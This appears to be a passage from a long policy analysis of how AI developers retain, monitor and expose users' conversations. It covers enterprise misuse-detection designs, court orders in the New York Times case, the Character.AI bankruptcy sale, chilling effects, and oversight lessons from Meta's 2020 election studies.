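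While Anthropic builds the system, it is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal business. On Amazon's platforms, this arrangement ends on 31 December 2026, according to an Amazon announcement reposted as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access to the new system. According to the current help page, the June rule still applies to zero-retention customers if Anthropic hasn't told them they are eligible.

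### Comparing the designs

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who can hold the keys | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read flagged text | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
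| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |

The June rule is probably the strongest for detection, because Anthropic's reviewers could read the text behind an alert, confirm real misuse, clear false alarms, and compare cases from different customers. Suppose a thief steals passwords from five companies and carries out a fifth of an attack through each. With the text in five separate cloud accounts, each company may receive a weak alert about its own part, and it isn't clear how anyone would connect the alerts. OpenAI would at least have five signals to compare. Anthropic's descriptions don't mention a similar report to its own staff.

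Sending alerts to the customer also assumes that the customer is innocent. That is reasonable for a bank with a stolen password, but less so for a front company or an organisation whose own security team is behind the misuse. Anthropic partly guards against this by choosing which customers are eligible. Its real-time filters and enforcement systems have also continued to apply to customers with temporary zero retention.

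The newer designs protect privacy better because a curious employee at the developer can't open the conversations. But the software still has to unlock the text and read it. The DeepLearning.AI analysis distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia adds, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. Gogia describes the original disagreement as one over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold only the alert.

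Safety research also suffers if nobody can use a customer's conversations to train classifiers or read them to see what went wrong, because mistakes in those conversations will be harder to correct. Anthropic had wanted the retained data partly to reduce its safeguards' false alarms, according to Forrester. The developers will presumably learn from other people's chats instead, mostly those of consumers.

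Outsiders can verify very little about any of the three. In early September neither company had published an independent audit, explained in detail how its software would access the text, or disclosed what counts as unsafe. Customers with their own storage can check their access logs to see what opened their files and when, but not what the developer's software did with the text after reading it.

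In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes tools that include confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running. A customer can compare that statement with a program that independent experts have examined, and release the decryption keys only if the two match. This is stronger than a policy because the developer can't quietly swap in a program that copies the text. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker, someone has to examine every update, and the method proves little if the program is secret. Tetali also lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

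### Why consumers were not offered the same

Large customers could refuse the terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of its best customers would not use a model it had released, and a rival was trying to win them over. Consumers who dislike the terms can leave too, but one lost subscription goes unnoticed, and consumers have no equivalent of the security chiefs who spoke to Anthropic on behalf of the largest US banks.

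There are also better reasons for treating organizations and individuals differently. A hospital or law firm has legal duties to people who never chose Claude, and has staff who can investigate an alert. Sending an alert to an individual who is using Claude to plan a fraud would only warn them. Most people also don't have a cloud account or know how to manage encryption keys.

These reasons explain why consumers need a different system, but they don't justify offering them no system at all. OpenAI's second design, in which the company stores encrypted text and its staff see only a category and a severity, doesn't need a corporate security team. An app could manage the key on the user's phone. If the software detected serious misuse, the company could suspend the account based on that signal, and the user could decide whether to reveal the text in an appeal. Apple has offered consumers something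 related since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute handles some AI requests on servers designed to keep nothing afterwards, and Apple publishes the software so that outside experts can inspect it. But it doesn't do the hard part, which is looking for misuse across requests.

Axios reports that OpenAI's controls currently exclude ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. A small therapy practice on one of these plans therefore gets weaker protection than a bank, even though its notes may be far more intimate than the bank's files.

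### The New York Times orders

A court can order a developer to keep a conversation or show it to somebody else, however carefully the developer controls its own staff. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers filed similar suits. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and feared that people who had used it to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

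OpenAI had been erasing deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep both deleted and temporary chats indefinitely. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with customers who built their own software on OpenAI's models without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, and it did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

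Users were not parties to the case. One asked to intervene and called the order a nationwide mass surveillance programme, but Judge Wang rejected the request, reasoning that an order to preserve evidence was not mass surveillance. Her reasoning had some merit, since nobody was reading the chats to look for wrongdoing. But people had deleted their chats because OpenAI told them that deletion worked, and they couldn't have known that a copyright dispute would change this. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept some of those it had already preserved.

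The second order went further by requiring OpenAI to hand over conversations. The publishers had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Judge Wang rejected that offer in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details. Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

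OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 conversations were relevant, and the other side's lawyers and experts would receive almost 20 million that were not. The judges replied that even chats without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they show what people normally use ChatGPT for. They also relied on the removal of names and on a protective order that restricts who may see the logs and why.

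The protective order is the stronger of these safeguards. Someone could still recognise a story after the names are removed, and the court would bind a lawyer who did so but not a member of the public. Judge Stein also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. They had done so to get an answer from a chatbot, however, and on Nissenbaum's account of privacy, agreeing to share information in one setting does not settle who may have it in another.

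Zero retention is the only arrangement in this dispute that clearly avoids the problem. Anthropic's new system could be very different from zero retention in court, although Anthropic announced that it gives customers the same privacy, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the claim. With zero retention, Anthropic has no store of a bank's prompts to produce, whereas a bank using the new safeguards keeps them in its own cloud account, where somebody suing the bank could demand them. Whether somebody suing Anthropic could reach them there is unsettled. The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, so a short retention period would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the software's ability to spot slow attacks.

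### The sale of Character.AI

A developer that goes bankrupt may also sell its users' conversations, which can be among its more valuable assets, to pay its creditors. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. People had used it to talk to invented characters, often for hours and often about their feelings. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats.

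A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, which the court still had to approve. According to Character.AI's announcement, the service will keep running and user data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

US bankruptcy law gives users some protection if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information. The company must either sell the information in a way that fits the policy or get the court's approval, after an independent ombudsman has looked at the effect on customers. But many privacy policies allow data to move to a new owner, which largely removes this protection. Users of those services have nominally agreed to the transfer without knowing who the buyer would be.

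Excluding minors is worthwhile, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date will appear in its records as an adult. If a user gave their real age at 16 and is now 19, their teenage conversations may also be treated as part of an adult account.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe faced the same dispute in 2025, when it went bankrupt while holding the DNA data of about 15 million people. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's consent. The court approved a sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, which promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. A similar promise would help Character.AI's users, but the best protection is deleting old conversations long before any sale. If a safety team keeps chats for years in case they prove useful,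 a future owner of the company could get them too. The same risk applies to Anthropic's five-year retention of training data, though Anthropic shows no sign of going bankrupt.

### Do people hold back when they know they are watched?

Storing conversations can harm people even when nobody misuses the records, because those who fear monitoring may stop asking about suicide, debt or abuse. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It would also distort the data that safety researchers want. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting.

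In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. After the Snowden revelations, visits fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on the measure, and went from a rising trend to a falling one. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so people seem to have avoided something harmless because it might look bad. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to interest the government.

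Neither study could randomly assign people to learn about surveillance, so other news that summer may explain part of the change. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) randomly assigned some of its 255 participants to read a reminder that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them whether they would comment on a post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they thought most others disagreed with them. But this was one small experiment about stating a political opinion, and participants only reported what they would do.

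The effects may also fade. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), Sören Preibusch found only small and mostly brief changes in how people protected their privacy online.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. Searching is the closest comparison, since people ask chatbots many of the same questions. But in 2013 people feared a government that could put them on a watch list or in prison. A developer can usually do no more than close an account, at least until a court or the police ask for the logs. Chatbots also answer warmly and remember what users tell them, which may make users forget that other people could read the conversation. Tran and colleagues found that people discuss their health with ChatGPT even while doubting that their chats will stay private. Those people may still have left out the worst details, and a survey of topics can't show whether they did.

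In the 2014 experiment reported in *It's only a computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health and feelings to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that software was running it, and others believed that a person was controlling it remotely. Those who believed it was software were less afraid to disclose things and showed their sadness more openly. If chatbot users react similarly, they will hold back more when a person might read their conversations than when only software scans them. That favours designs in which the developer's staff can't open the text, and suggests that Project Lily may have reduced candour more than Clio. However, the interviewees were not worrying about access by courts or future owners.

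Businesses have given the clearest demonstration so far that storing conversations changes how people use AI. Microsoft and others kept work away from Fable 5 because Anthropic would store it. These companies had lawyers and made the decision deliberately, and a frightened teenager will behave differently. Developers could find out how ordinary users react. OpenAI could check whether the share of conversations about health or suicide fell after the preservation order in May 2025, or after the news about its contractors in September 2026, and whether people who kept using its products began to say less. It would need only counts from before and after each date, which it could publish without revealing anything about an individual.

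## Facebook's 2020 election studies and outside oversight of company research

If OpenAI published such counts, outsiders would have to trust that it had counted honestly. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, had the same problem before the 2020 US presidential election. Many people blamed its platforms for dividing the country, and few would have believed a study by its own staff that cleared them. Meta's researchers therefore approached two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Academics and Meta staff then planned 17 papers on how Facebook and Instagram had affected the election.

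### Who controlled the work

Meta paid for the project but did not pay the academics. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block a result. However, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) lists nine academics, including Stroud and Tucker, who had other ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

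The researchers registered their analysis plans before they had the data. This mattered when Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump, an effect equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden. The result was significant by the usual test (P = 0.015), but the researchers had committed to a stricter test that adjusted for the number of outcomes they were checking, and the result narrowly failed it, at 0.076 against a limit of 0.05. Without the plan, either side could have accused them of choosing the test that suited them.

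Meta kept control of the raw data. Its staff wrote the code that prepared the records for analysis, and the academics reviewed and approved it, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the whole project, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics never had individual users' records on their own computers but could watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also stopped the academics from inventing new versions of the feed, which some had wanted to test as a remedy for polarisation.

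### Who agreed, and who was never asked

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the study that paid people to deactivate their accounts. About 673,000 clicked on the invitation, and 52,821, or about one in 200 of those invited, consented and were willing to deactivate. Participants got $25 for staying off Facebook for a week or $150 for six weeks, plus up to $45 for answering surveys. The low response suggests that few ordinary users may agree when a company asks them to take part in research, though giving up Facebook is a lot more to ask than sharing a conversation.

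In another experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users who had given informed consent. For three months, they showed half of these users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, with no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. The experiment had protections that Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment lacked. The researchers reduced these posts rather than increasing them because that seemed less likely to do harm, and they planned to stop before the election if the experiment affected participants' welfare much more than expected. Participants could also withdraw their data until February 2023, when the researchers cut the link between survey answers and identities.

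The same paper also describes what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw, about 231 million people each month, and the researchers do not mention consent for this part. Facebook's software gave each adult user a political score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the researchers used the scores to calculate what share of each person's feed came from their own political side. The typical user's share was 50.4%, and only about a fifth of users had a share above three-quarters. A related paper on political news covered 208 million users. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), disputed that paper's claim that the feed algorithm increased segregation.

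OpenAI and MIT later made the same distinction between their trial and the logs. Facebook couldn't have gotten the count from volunteers, because Nyhan's participants used Facebook more than average and saw more content from their own political side. Still, the company scored the political leanings of nearly every American adult on its platform for a study most of them never heard of.

### Independence by permission

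Wagner's job was to judge whether the academics had been independent. He sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In a 2023 article in *Science* called "Independence by Permission", he concluded that the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. But he did not think the project was a model for others, because the academics had been independent only as far as Meta allowed.

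For example, the academics working on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them said it was a pity they hadn't been able to use such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have. Meta was already using another kind of network data for a different paper in the project. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him, however, that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders in that position can only ask for what they know exists, so an academic who didn't know that an AI developer scored chats for distress would not ask to see the scores.

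Meta also influenced the order of the papers by recommending that the experiments be finished first. Its researchers had told Wagner that the experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects, so the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. Wagner noted that the order could have an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

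Meta and Wagner disagreed about how independent the research was and what it showed. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and quoted Wagner on the findings. But Wagner had also written that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", a line that the University of Wisconsin–Madison reproduces. Meta's Nick Clegg presented the papers as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the evidence and rebutted a claim that no serious critic had made. Stroud and Tucker had at least persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers were out.

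### The emergency changes of 2020

A more technical problem emerged in 2024. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had switched some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept Facebook's normal algorithm. Those who kept the algorithm saw 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources, which made it seem to protect users against misinformation.

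But the experiment did not test Meta's normal algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, many of them meant to hold back false claims about voter fraud, and that the paper did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

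Suppose people with the newest-first feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts and people with the algorithm saw 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, which is 22% fewer than the newest-first feed rather than 41% fewer. The true correction may well be smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election rumours could have hidden part of the drop. Their criticism weakens the finding about what people saw much more than the finding that the feed hardly changed people's opinions, although they think some other results might not hold in a normal period either.

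Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. In a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the academics maintained that it had no control over the paper's conclusions. If Meta is right, the academics could have told their readers about the changes. The editor of *Science*, Holden Thorp, saw no need for a correction but ran an editorial so that readers would learn of the concerns. The journal did publish a correction on 6 December 2024, listed as Guess (2024), but the listing gives no details of what it corrected.

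The registered plan constrained the academics but not Meta. This would be a bigger problem with chatbots, which developers update constantly. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, and anyone comparing two groups of distressed users that autumn would have needed to know the date. Outside researchers therefore need both the data and a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its filters.

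### Review inside the company

A hypothetical study can help compare the main designs for oversight. A developer wants to find out whether its chatbot encourages eating disorders. It plans to search the chats of 500,000 users, follow each user for three months, and have employees read 300 of the worst conversations.

Facebook set up an internal review process after the row over its emotion experiment. Jackman (2016) describes the process at that time in *Research review at Facebook*. Employees had to propose every study to a research lead, a subject expert trained in ethics. The lead could quickly approve a study such as a test of a button's colour. A study of a particular group of people, or something deeply personal, went to five reviewers with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. It could begin only if all five agreed that the benefits were clear and the risks had been addressed.

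The eating-disorder study would certainly go to the five reviewers. They could ask why it needs three months of linked chats and reject it before anyone opened a file. But the benefits they weighed included benefits to Facebook, and Jackman does not mention asking users for consent. The process also gave outsiders no way to learn whether the group had ever refused a study, or which ones. Outside experts sometimes gave advice but, as far as Jackman's account shows, had no vote.

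The law professor Ryan Calo had suggested something similar before the emotion experiment became public. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) proposed that a government agency or the industry commission a set of ethical principles for research on consumers, similar to the Belmont Report. Each large company would then form a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering, to apply them. In return, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a company with a good enough committee more leniently. Calo argued that university-style review would not suit companies, which have to work fast and keep trade secrets. He called the proposal a thought experiment and admitted that companies would find plenty of ways to game it.

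Shared principles would improve on Facebook's system because outsiders could hold every company to the same text. But Calo's way of sorting studies fits safety research badly. He would fast-track projects "clearly intended to benefit consumers" and scrutinize projects like a study of how long cinemagoers will sit through advertisements before they want their money back. The eating-disorder study is clearly meant to help people, so it might get through quickly even though it involves three months of intimate chats. Facebook's rule, which sorted studies by how personal they were, would work better here.

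### Review through universities and hired boards

A developer can also bring in an academic co-author and rely on the university's ethics board. This failed in 2014 because Cornell decided the experiment was Facebook's own work. The 2020 project did better because Meta itself applied for approval from the ethics board of NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, though no law required it to. The board approved the project as a whole. Although the board was independent of Meta, it was not independent of the research, because NORC also collected survey data for the project.

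The academics also consulted their own universities, but partly about analysing data that Meta and NORC had already aggregated and de-identified. A university could reasonably conclude that such work needs little review. If the developer in the example gave its co-author only totals, the co-author's university would probably conclude the same, and nobody there would ask about the 300 conversations that employees read.

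A company can close this gap by hiring a board to review the entire study, as OpenAI and MIT did for their trial. A board that depends on companies for its fees may be too lenient, but it can refuse to approve a study, and its members don't work for the team that wants the results. Calo's worry about speed looks exaggerated. The opportunity for the 2020 project arose in the spring, and the experiments had approval when they began in late September.

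### Secure rooms

Ethics boards check whether a study should go ahead, but someone else has to check whether its results are right. The data from the 2020 project went to an archive at the University of Michigan, where outside researchers can analyse them in a "virtual data enclave", a controlled computer system that the archive supervises. Researchers apply to the archive rather than to Meta, and need approval from their own ethics board. They may use the data only to study elections or to check the published findings, because that is what participants were told.

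This works well for people who agreed to it. For chat logs, the developer could put its counts into the room, such as how often the chatbot gave advice on extreme dieting each month, and outsiders could redo the statistics. But they would need to read chats to find out whether the software had recognised extreme dieting correctly. Wagner told Hendrix that Meta had been most reluctant about close reading of what people had written, for reasons of privacy and public relations.

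Researchers in a secure room also see only the data the company puts there. In 2021 Facebook admitted that an earlier dataset it had given researchers mistakenly left out about half of its US users. *New model for industry-academic partnerships* proposes a partial solution. A small group of trusted academics sees what data the company holds and agrees to keep its secrets, and other academics then do the research and can publish without the company's approval. Such a group could have told the Facebook team that network data existed.

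### A legal right to data

All of these arrangements depend on the company's goodwill. Bagchi and colleagues could check Meta's algorithm only because Meta had once released a dataset of links that people shared, which it had not updated since 2022. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. It now applies at least partly to a chatbot, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so nobody has yet used the right against it. The decisions announced that day did not cover Claude or Gemini.

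*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get access to a service's data. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profits, can collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. This is useful on Reddit but of little use on ChatGPT, where almost everything of interest is private. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request other data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to minors, public health and mental well-being. A national regulator, presumably Ireland's in OpenAI's case, decides on the request. The company can ask for changes if the request threatens its security or trade secrets.

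The eating-disorder question seems to fit Article 40(4) well, but ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. A designation can cover only part of a service. Snapchat's, for example, covers its social network but not its private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway, but the Commission has not decided. If it disagrees with them, a researcher might get data on what ChatGPT tells teenagers who search the web for diets, but not on what it tells teenagers who confide in it.

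The right also doesn't replace review beforehand. Article 40 could let a vetted researcher look into the risk, but it would not let them stop the developer from running its own study or guarantee that they heard about the study.

### What AI developers disclose about their own reviews

The largest studies of chatbot users come with much less information about oversight than Meta's did.

| Study | Review that the developer or its researchers disclosed |
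|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT's trial with volunteers | Approval by WCG IRB, an outside ethics board |
| OpenAI's three-month analysis of heavy users' logs | No ethics review |
| OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis | No ethics review; outside clinicians reviewed the definitions |
| OpenAI's replays of private chats | No ethics review; public registration of the forecasts |
| Anthropic's study of disempowerment | No ethics review |
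| Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers | Its own legal and privacy teams; a privacy test of the results by Imperial College London |

"No ethics review" means that the company reported none, though it may have held internal meetings that it didn't mention. But for these studies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a standing committee, its members, its criteria, or a project that the committee turned down. Facebook disclosed more than that in its 2016 account, although the account was self-serving in places. An AI developer could publish the same information with very little effort and without revealing any chats.

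### Showing private chats to more people

To check a developer's results properly, somebody outside the company has to see at least some of the conversations. The best-known example of outside access going wrong comes from Facebook. An academic at Cambridge University built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed, and it also collected data on their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on as many as 87 million people. After the scandal broke in 2018, companies could refuse almost any researcher by citing privacy, which was sometimes their real reason.

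For chatbots, the privacy objection to outside checks is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI already lets hundreds of contractors read conversations to improve ChatGPT's tone, so it can hardly argue that no outsider may read any. An outside checker would also need to read far fewer conversations than those contractors do. If a developer claims that 10% of the chats it flagged for eating disorders were false alarms, and an outsider reads 100 of the flagged chats at random and finds 30 false alarms, the claim is wrong. A sample of 100 is enough to expose a large error, though not to tell 10% from 13%. The outsider has to choose the sample, because the company could select chats that make its results look better.

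The checker could read the chats on the developer's own machines, without being able to copy anything, under a contract that forbids trying to identify anyone. Even so, one more person would see private details, such as a user's eating disorder. The participants in Meta's experiments had agreed beforehand that later researchers could use their data to check the findings, and a developer could offer its users the same choice in a separate setting. The checker would then read only the chats of people who had said yes. The software might make more mistakes on other people's chats, and the checker would not see those mistakes, but that seems better than showing another reader the chats of people who hadn't agreed to it.
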